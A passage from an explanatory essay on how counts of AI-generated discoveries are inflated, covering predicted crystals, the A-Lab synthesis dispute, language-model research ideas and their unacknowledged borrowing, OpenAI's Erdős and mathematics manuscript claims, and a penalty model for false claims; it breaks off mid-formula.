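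Zeni and colleagues had asked MatterGen for a chosen bulk modulus, not the highest possible one. This weakens one of Juelsholt's arguments, that the model should have proposed the known compound because its bulk modulus is higher (181 gigapascals against 169 for MatterGen's compound). Still, the figures show that the new ratio offers no obvious advantage in stiffness.

A single case is also weak evidence of how often MatterGen makes this mistake. Among its publicly available crystals, Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds except some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had themselves described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. In a broader test, Yamazaki and colleagues found known disordered counterparts for 3.7% of 10,000 MatterGen structures and about 1% of those from WyFormer, a generator trained on the same data that builds symmetry into each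 crystal. These are lower bounds too. Filtering by computed stability would not have removed many such cases. The team checked structures of this kind that were in the lowest-symmetry space group, from MatterGen and another generator, and 80% to 90% lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly.

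### A disordered compound can still be new

Even if the model's prediction of 80% to 84% is right, that doesn't mean chemists already know that share of the compounds, because about 91% of GNoME's structures have formulas missing from all 55 databases in MateriaViva. Even if the three rare earths in Tb₁₆Ho(ErIr₄)₃ are randomly mixed, for example, the composition may be one that nobody has made.

Juelsholt points out that one solid solution, a continuous range of mixtures on the same sites, can supply an essentially unlimited number of unreported formulas. Most would be of no interest. In Juelsholt's view, a new formula matters if nobody had considered that combination or region before, or if its exact proportions improve a property. TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition, because chemists had already mapped the range of tantalum–chromium oxides around it and a known oxide in that range is stiffer.

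Other mixtures are valuable because they are disordered. Jakob and colleagues cite lithium–molybdenum–chromium oxides with a disordered rock-salt structure, which researchers are studying as battery cathodes because disorder can improve their capacity and conductivity. Disorder can also make a prediction wrong. Calculations had suggested that LiMoN₂ would superconduct at a relatively high temperature, but the same researchers then found that disorder in its atomic positions spoils the superconductivity.

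## Testing claims in the laboratory and in use

A laboratory can test a predicted compound by trying to make it. Chemists may count the attempt as a success if it produces a powder that contains some of the right substance, or they may require a nearly pure sample or a crystal with every atom on its predicted site. In November 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported 41 successes. The long dispute over that number is largely about which of these criteria to apply.

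### How the A-Lab decided that it had made a compound

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave the A-Lab 58 target compounds and ran it for 17 days. They took the targets from the Materials Project, choosing entries that had no counterpart in ICSD and lay on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as any formula found in a reference handbook or a text-mined collection of published syntheses. They used Google DeepMind's data as a second check on stability, so the experiment did not test GNoME's list.

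The A-Lab handled each target as follows:

1. Programs trained on published syntheses propose up to five recipes, based on those for similar compounds.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. An X-ray instrument scans the product for eight minutes.
4. Software identifies the substances in the product and estimates each one's share of the weight.
5. If the target makes up more than half of the product, work on it stops. Otherwise, another program suggests new recipes until none are left.

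The fourth step relies entirely on X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered by successive layers of atoms reinforce each other at certain angles, so a crystalline powder gives a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights on which atoms the layers contain.

Two programs interpret the pattern. The first is a neural network. The team trained it separately for each target on simulated patterns of known substances containing the target's elements, plus a pattern calculated from the predicted crystal. The network processes each measurement 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and its most frequent answer becomes the result.

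The second program carries out Rietveld refinement, the standard way of fitting a calculated diffraction pattern to a measured one. It adjusts the cell dimensions, the particle size and the share of each substance, and the usual measure of misfit is

$$R_{wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}}-y_i^{\text{calculated}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}})^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the intensity at the *i*-th angle and $w_i$ is its weight. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they trained this program by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every reduction in $R_{wp}$. The training set was small, consisting of eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. When an automated fit was poor, researchers repeated it by hand. If they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted crystal with a disordered version of it.

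A program rewarded for reducing misfit improves the fit of whatever crystals it starts with. This reward leaves a gap similar to that of a count reward, because it does not penalise the program if a different, well-known substance would fit just as well.

Stopping at the first reported success also favours false successes, because a false failure leads to another attempt while a false success ends the search. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about six per target. Suppose that the software wrongly reported the target in 5% of failed attempts. Over six such attempts, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The real error rate may be lower, and errors on the same target are probably not independent, but even a small error rate per attempt can inflate the number of targets counted as made.

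The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds, or 71% of its targets. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, called this a "staggering" success rate.

### The reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues

Robert Palgrave, one of the chemists who had criticised GNoME's list, objected publicly soon after the paper appeared. He and Leslie Schoop then led a fuller study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which examined the original 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained after intervening by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. The headline figure of 41 therefore included compounds that did not meet the A-Lab's own rule for stopping.

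Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error in the other 36 compounds. The counts add up to more than 36 because many compounds had more than one kind.

| Error | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, whose published fit leaves several peaks unexplained |
| The crystal used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
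| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, which matches a known oxide with magnesium and nickel sharing sites |
| The compound was already on record | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how diffraction can detect ordering. The predicted crystal resembles table salt, with oxygen in place of chlorine and the two metals on separate sites. Layers whose metal atoms are half nickel alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium. This pattern repeats every 4.203 ångströms, so for the X-ray wavelength of 1.541 ångströms that many laboratories use, it should produce a peak at

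$$2\theta = 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1.541}{2\times 4.203}\right)\approx 21.1^\circ$$

If the metals mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, so neighbouring layers cancel each other's contribution at this angle and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. The width of the cell fits a mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, so the robots had made the right composition. But chemists have studied such mixtures for decades, and the A-Lab team's supplement now lists a 1992 report of this one.

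In other cases, the X-ray measurements could not have shown whether the atoms were ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the diffraction pattern. This affects Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, one of five lead–antimony oxides that the A-Lab reported. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of ordering would be a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

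Whether a sample passes the 50% threshold also depends on which substances are identified in it. Leeman and colleagues fitted the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ pattern with four known substances, two of them unreacted starting materials. Only 21% of the sample by weight was an oxide with the target's composition, and that oxide was a known disordered one.

They accept at most three of the 58 targets (5%) as correctly made. All three had already appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023, so they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of the three, CaFe₂P₂O₉, is a close case because mineralogists reported it as a natural mineral in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper.

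The reanalysis has limits too, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published figures, without the instrument's settings, and did not carry out full fits for all 43 compounds. They based some of their alternatives only on matching the main peaks, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Their evidence therefore better supports the claim that the A-Lab team had not proved its case than the claim that almost none of the targets had formed.

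### Ceder's reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 to Palgrave's first criticisms. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He later told Nature that making a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound "is typically characterized as a success". The A-Lab paper also counts such a product as a success if it keeps the predicted composition and the same basic structure.

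This criterion is a reasonable test of a recipe, because a chemist who wants the compound may not care that the calculation used a more ordered structure than the real one. But anyone who uses it to decide whether the A-Lab made a target should also use it to decide whether the target was new.

| What counts as the target | Was it made? | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predicted ordered crystal | Rarely proved | Usually |
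| The ordered crystal or a disordered version | Much more often | Much less often |

The original claim of 41 novel compounds used the generous rule for success and the strict one for novelty. Neither rule gives a total near 41 when applied to both. Song and colleagues showed that even a simple search by formula finds existing records for more of the targets if it includes disordered compounds.

In a January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation". They had meant that the materials were new to the platform, not necessarily to science. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis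 after publication.

The corrected success rate is 63%. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 listed in Leeman and colleagues' table of errors, which leaves out the samples that were less than half target material and includes the two made with human help. A summary above the corrected text in PubMed Central still gives the A-Lab's result as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

The A-Lab team has thus dropped the claim that 41 compounds were new to science. In the corrected paper, the team also acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many targets, and that many samples contained prominent by-products. "New to the platform" fairly describes a test in which the software had no recipe for the target, but it is the weakest sense of "new", and readers of the original paper could hardly have guessed that "novel" meant this.

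The two sides still disagree about what was in the samples. Leeman and colleagues wrote that, for at least 40 of the 43 compounds, the data support the conclusion that the predicted material had not formed. Szymanski and colleagues now report that, for 36 targets, they can fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Their new analysis deserves some weight because they had the original data and compared the targets with known alternatives. But they count a disordered version of a target as the target, so a good fit does not show that the atoms are ordered or that the compound is new.

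It is also unclear whether the A-Lab made anything new to science. The corrected supplement lists no earlier report of CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆ or KBaPrWO₆, all of which were in the original count. These are among the best remaining candidates, but Leeman and colleagues found the evidence for them weak. The fits for the two tungsten compounds miss clear peaks. The expected diffraction pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of the known Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so diffraction alone cannot easily show that any calcium entered the crystal. Measuring the elements in a pure sample would help settle this, and Leeman and colleagues recommend doing so for every claim of a new compound.

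The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of these failures to slow reactions and three to faulty calculations. In one case of faulty calculation, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound, instead. DFT had wrongly placed LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, which made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable. Across all the targets, computed stability showed no clear relation to success, although the team had selected only compounds on or very near the hull.

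### Whether the predictions are useful

A correctly identified compound may still have no use, and GNoME's defenders have mostly offered evidence that its predicted crystals exist. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. These are apparently the 736 matches with ICSD, which do not show that GNoME helped anyone make them.

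The spokesperson's other example is better evidence that GNoME has helped researchers. Its structures guided a search for caesium chlorides, compounds that might be of interest for optoelectronics and energy storage. *Efficient Exploratory Synthesis of Quaternary Cesium Chlorides Guided by In Silico Predictions* (2024) describes how chemists heated mixed powders, used X-rays to follow the reactions as they happened, and then tried to make the promising targets in the laboratory. It reports a new compound, Cs₂LiIrCl₆, and new structural forms of Cs₂LiCrCl₆ and Cs₂LiRuCl₆, along with failed attempts. These are small numbers beside 381,000, but they come from a study that set out to make predicted crystals and reported its failures. Because the study covered only one chemical family, it cannot give a success rate for the whole list.

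GNoME's announcement also included 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that these would survive a battery's voltages. Song and colleagues found a separate reason for caution about conductors predicted by computation in general. A common shortcut uses simple rules relating bond lengths to charge to estimate the energy barrier a lithium ion must cross to move through a crystal. Lower barriers should go with higher conductivity, but when Song and colleagues compared these estimates with conductivity measured at room temperature in 48 crystals, the rank correlation was −0.03, practically zero.

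With only 48 crystals, the true correlation could still be as strong as about −0.3. The result concerns this shortcut and is not a test of GNoME's 528 candidates, but it shows why passing a computed threshold is weak evidence that a crystal will conduct well.

A dispute over materials for carbon capture concerns only their usefulness, because the materials already existed. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology studied metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules. They used DFT to calculate how strongly more than 8,000 experimentally reported frameworks bind carbon dioxide, and trained a faster model on the results. In May 2024 they reported that more than 100 of the frameworks should bind it strongly enough to be of interest for removing it directly from the air.

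Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that the candidates were not viable for capturing carbon dioxide from air. He suggested that the excitement of the AI tool had left the researchers "a little bit blinded to the reality". Strong binding is only one requirement. Air is about 0.04% carbon dioxide and usually contains far more water vapour, so a useful framework must pick out the carbon dioxide. It must also release the gas later without using too much energy. The number of frameworks that meet one requirement is therefore weak evidence of how many would meet them all.

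Smit and Garcia (2026) have since made a broader argument in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*. They contrast materials science with image and language generation, which AI has transformed. They argue that AI needs to be combined with deep chemical insight because data on materials are scarce and synthesis is complex. The Meta researchers had presented their candidates as proof of principle, and a fast model could still help researchers choose which frameworks to study further. Smit's objection is harder to answer if "more than 100" is read as a count of carbon-capture materials.

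### Generating and screening with the same budget

Someone who needs a material with a particular property can generate new crystals or search known ones. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving each the same number of attempts. They looked for crystals with a bulk modulus of at least 250 gigapascals (GPa) that were mechanically stable, meaning that any small deformation would raise their energy.

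The team used MatterGen to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus of 400 GPa and kept 1,074 distinct structures. For comparison, they screened the 13.5 million crystals in their combined database that had no recorded bulk modulus. They ranked both groups with the same model and checked the top 100 from each, first with MatterSim, a fast learned substitute for DFT, and then with DFT itself. They also screened two narrower groups, one limited to crystals from experimental databases and the other to crystals with evidence that someone had made them. The DFT totals are mostly below 100 because they include only calculations that met the team's requirements.

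| Source of the candidates | Passed with MatterSim | Passed with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by MatterGen | 100 of 100 | 98 of 98 |
| All database crystals | 55 of 100 | 55 of 94 |
| Crystals from experimental databases | 63 of 100 | 63 of 85 |
| Crystals with evidence of synthesis | 50 of 100 | 56 of 77 |

MatterGen clearly had the higher success rate, but the threshold favored it because its target was a bulk modulus of 400 GPa and a crystal needed only 250 GPa to count as a success. Screening found the stiffest crystal, at 440 GPa, compared with 401 GPa for the stiffest one MatterGen generated.

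The successful generated crystals were also very similar to one another. All 98 contain osmium, an element the A-Lab team had excluded as too rare, and they cover only five combinations of elements. Eighty have a composition already on record. The successful crystals from the experimental databases cover 25 combinations of elements, and those from the group with evidence of synthesis cover 39.

Screening the whole database also produced redundant hits. Of the 55 crystals that passed with MatterSim, 44 were forms of carbon that differ in how their layers stack. Of the 55 that passed with DFT, between 20 and 36, depending on the matching test, were linked to entries whose bulk modulus was already on record. Ranking by predicted stiffness barely raised the success rate. At the top of the list, 59% passed with DFT, compared with 58% (54 of 93) in a random sample of the 228,413 database crystals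 predicted to exceed 250 GPa. If that sample is representative, roughly 130,000 crystals in the database meet the target, so either route can easily produce many hits.

MatterGen's developers had reported a much better result for generation. With 180 DFT calculations, they found 106 stable, unique and new structures above 400 GPa, compared with 40 from screening. Song and colleagues' best generated crystal barely reached 400 GPa, so the two studies probably used different candidates or calculated stiffness differently. The comparison covers one property and one generator, and generation might do better on other properties.

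The most valuable result for a user may be a crystal that does not count as a new structure. Song and colleagues' wider search for stiff materials found ReN₂, a rhenium nitride that chemists had already made at high pressure. Its measured bulk modulus is 428 GPa, but none of the 55 databases included that value. The model's prediction of 349 GPa was too low, but still high enough for the search to select ReN₂.

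## Counting hypotheses and research ideas from language models

A language model can propose a research idea in seconds, so a list of ideas is even easier to lengthen than a list of crystals. It is also harder to check, because a program can compare the coordinates of two crystals and calculate their energies, but a hypothesis has neither. Each of the earlier checks therefore needs a substitute.

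| Check | Crystal | Research idea | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold up? | Compare its energy with the hull | Carry it out | Check the proof, sometimes by computer |
| Does it repeat another entry? | Match the structures | Compare the texts | Compare the statements |
| Is it already on record? | Search structure databases | Search the literature | Search the literature |

### Four thousand ideas and two hundred different ones

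In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate ideas on seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing factual errors. They expected only a few ideas to be good, so they generated 4,000 short ones per topic. In each request, they listed the titles of the earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

To find repeats, the team used a smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

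$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. After reading sample pairs, the team set the cutoff at 0.8. An idea was a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic exceeded this.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas generated per topic, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran almost the same program with 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones, so generating eight times as many had added only about 45%. Someone paid per idea could have claimed 28,000 ideas across the seven topics, though only about 1,400 were distinct.

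The cutoff, like a structure matcher's tolerance, can link very different ideas through a chain of similar ones. The test can also miss duplicates, because two descriptions of the same method in different words may have quite different embeddings. A different cutoff would change the figure of 200, though probably not the tendency to level off.

### Scores before and after the work

Si and colleagues then compared 49 of the top-ranked AI ideas with 49 that experts had written for the study. They put all the ideas into the same format and style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones came from the AI. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

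The human ideas were not the experts' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. When the team used half of them to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Five automated judges built on language models agreed with the human reviewers between 43% and 53% of the time. A developer who used such a judge as a reward would mostly be rewarding noise or the judge's quirks. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and focus less on novelty than experts' reviews do.

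For the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher was randomly given one idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from humans. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

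| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended slightly lower, but with only 43 projects the final differences are not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

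Running the experiments cannot make an idea less original, so the fall in the novelty score probably reflects what the reviewers could see. In the second study they had results and code, and they spent 53 minutes on each review instead of 32. The AI ideas had also been selected from about 200 per topic, based only on their written descriptions. Such selection favours ideas that read better than they work, as would a reward based on first impressions.

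### Borrowing without acknowledgement

The reviewers in the 2024 study judged how novel an idea seemed. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to assume that a document contained plagiarism and look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the program that Si and colleagues had used, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

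The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A 5 meant that every part of the method had a counterpart in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed those papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors raises the total to 18, or 36%. The experts found only two of the 50 completely original. Five of the 14 published showcases were among the confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals.

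One of the showcases, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model is. Its method follows a 2023 paper step by step but calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the proposal was plagiarism, which the reviewers in the 2024 study had missed.

As with Cheetham and Seshadri's ten crystals, there was no comparison group. Human researchers reuse methods too, but the experts did not examine human proposals under the same instructions. Telling the experts to expect plagiarism may also have raised their scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed cases are good evidence that the automatic novelty check was failing, but not that language models borrow more than people do.

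That check, which searched an academic database for similar papers and had a language model compare them with the proposal, rejected only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the copy and the original, it detected the copying 89% of the time. When it had to find the original through the database, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Two other tools, OpenScholar and the commercial service Turnitin, detected none of the 36 copies they received. The test included only copies, so it does not measure false alarms, but it shows that the main difficulty is finding the earlier paper. A reward that relies on such a search will often go to known ideas.

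Repetition inflated the raw count much more than borrowing did. Removing duplicates eliminated 95% of the ideas, and removing confirmed borrowing might eliminate a quarter of the rest. Most of these figures come from a single model released in 2024, and newer models may repeat and borrow less.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine reports that he did this partly because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved.

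In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search", because it had found a 20-year-old solution to one of the Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then reported answers to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, described this as GPT-5 having "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

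Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published answers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

This is the same error as treating a crystal as new because one database lacks it. Here the reference set was one person's knowledge of the literature, and Bloom had never claimed that it was complete. The false claim also hid a useful result, since finding a forgotten proof saves mathematicians from looking for another. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature searches.

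Some later solutions were new. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao accepted GPT-5.2's proofs of three Erdős problems as original, but called them "lowest-hanging fruit". Counting each kind of success separately is a simple way to avoid the confusion. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the month after the episode, has separate chapters for rediscovered results, literature searches and new results.

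### The release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Many are much stronger than the 2025 claims, but the headline number again depends on what you count.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts in the original release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after the first withdrawals |
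| 372 | Groups of related results |
| About 234 | Groups that OpenAI claims are full solutions |
| About 156 | Groups whose main result has a proof that a computer has checked |

The last two figures apply percentages to the 372 groups. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put claimed full solutions at 63%, solutions of special cases at another 27%, and computer-checked proofs at 42%. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a group can also contain consequences and alternative proofs of the main result. These may be worth having, but counting manuscripts gives almost twice as many discoveries as counting groups.

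Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not quite a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The model may have solved other problems, and it may have produced many wrong proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The failures would help readers judge the unchecked proofs, because a model that writes a convincing false proof for every hard problem deserves less trust than one that abstains when it can't solve a problem. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which gave it little encouragement to abstain.

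#### What a formal proof can check

The computer-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of an argument. This check is a much stronger test than a DFT calculation. If the software accepts a proof, the statement in the Lean code follows from its assumptions.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement in the code differs from the advertised theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk is small for one of the most important results, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. The theorem shows that the function has no zeros in a region where nobody could rule them out before. The positions of the zeros determine how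 regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released a month earlier, did not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, though by a different argument. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

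Most of the 372 groups have no formal proof of the main result. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because a sign error in one also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but they cover only the problems found by then. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research at this level. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain potentially serious errors.

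#### Novelty and importance

Lean accepts correct proofs of both known and new theorems, so the rediscovered Erdős solutions would have passed if someone had written them in Lean. A test for both correctness and novelty would also be easy to pass. A program could add two random 40-digit numbers and prove that the sum is right. That theorem would almost certainly be new, but nobody would need it. This trivial method would score nearly 100%, as with random enumeration of crystals.

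A list of problems that people already care about prevents this, provided that people chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the fact that a question is on the list is weaker evidence that its answer matters.

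A correct and important proof can also be presented as more original than it is. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. The October manuscripts may cite other authors better. Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he had looked at did, and OpenAI has promised further improvements.

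The results in the release also vary widely in value. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the zeta result "a very strong intermediate result", and Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Counting such papers does not measure how much mathematics has advanced.

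Checking results takes far longer than producing them. OpenAI says a result takes about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro on average, whereas experts may need months to assess a major proof. Companies can get credit for announcing results well before experts have checked them. In September OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. In late October it claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory, while withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of physicists was satisfied with it.

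With a fixed set of problems, a developer cannot raise the count by adding easier questions or proving the same result twice. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his site. Each model has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. This does not contradict the October release, which came from a different model and a different set of problems. The benchmark gives no credit for asking a good new question, and it still depends on Bloom knowing which problems are unsolved.

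## Setting a penalty for false claims

The checks described so far can expose a false entry, but a developer who loses nothing when that happens still has a reason to list it. Suppose that every entry goes through a reliable check, that a true one earns a credit of *b*, and that a false one costs a penalty of *c*. If an entry has probability *p* of being true, listing it is worth on average

$$pb-(1-p)c$$

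This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side is the claim threshold. With *c* at zero the threshold is also zero, so any entry with the slightest chance of being true is worth listing. To get a threshold of *t*, the penalty has to be

$$c=\frac{bt}{1-t}$$

A confidence threshold of 50% needs a penalty for a false claim equal to the credit for a true one. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of three times the credit, 90% needs nine times, and 99% needs ninety-nine times. "True" means only that an entry passed the check, so a true but redundant entry still earns the full credit.

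### A million candidates

Take an invented search with a million candidates, of which just under 2% are true. The developer cannot tell which ones, but can sort them into four groups with accurate probabilities:

| Chance of being true | Candidates | True ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 900 |

With a credit of 1 for each true entry, the developer's best list depends on the penalty as follows:

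| Penalty | Claim threshold | Entries listed | True entries | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000,000 | 19,400 | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100,000 | 18,500 | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20,000 | 14,500 | 72.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Even a penalty of one-hundredth of the credit removes 900,000 entries, of which only 900 were true. The penalty for 90% confidence excludes far more true entries, over half of the total. That may be right if each entry leads to months of laboratory work, but it is too strict if the next step is a quick calculation.

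The threshold applies to each entry separately. A rule that only required 90% of the whole list to be true would be looser, because the developer could combine the 10,000 good entries with 1,250 of those that have a 50% chance of being true and still meet it.

### Checking only part of the list

Nobody can make and analyse hundreds of thousands of crystals. Suppose that checkers audit a random fraction *a* of the entries and that the rest earn credit unchecked. A true entry then always earns *b*. A false one earns *b* if it escapes the audit and loses *c* if it doesn't. The average value of listing an entry is

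$$b-(1-p)\,a\,(b+c)$$

Setting this to zero at *p* = *t* gives the audit formula:

$$c=b\left(\frac{1}{a(1-t)}-1\right)$$

With a full audit it reduces to the earlier result. With a credit of 1, the penalties are:

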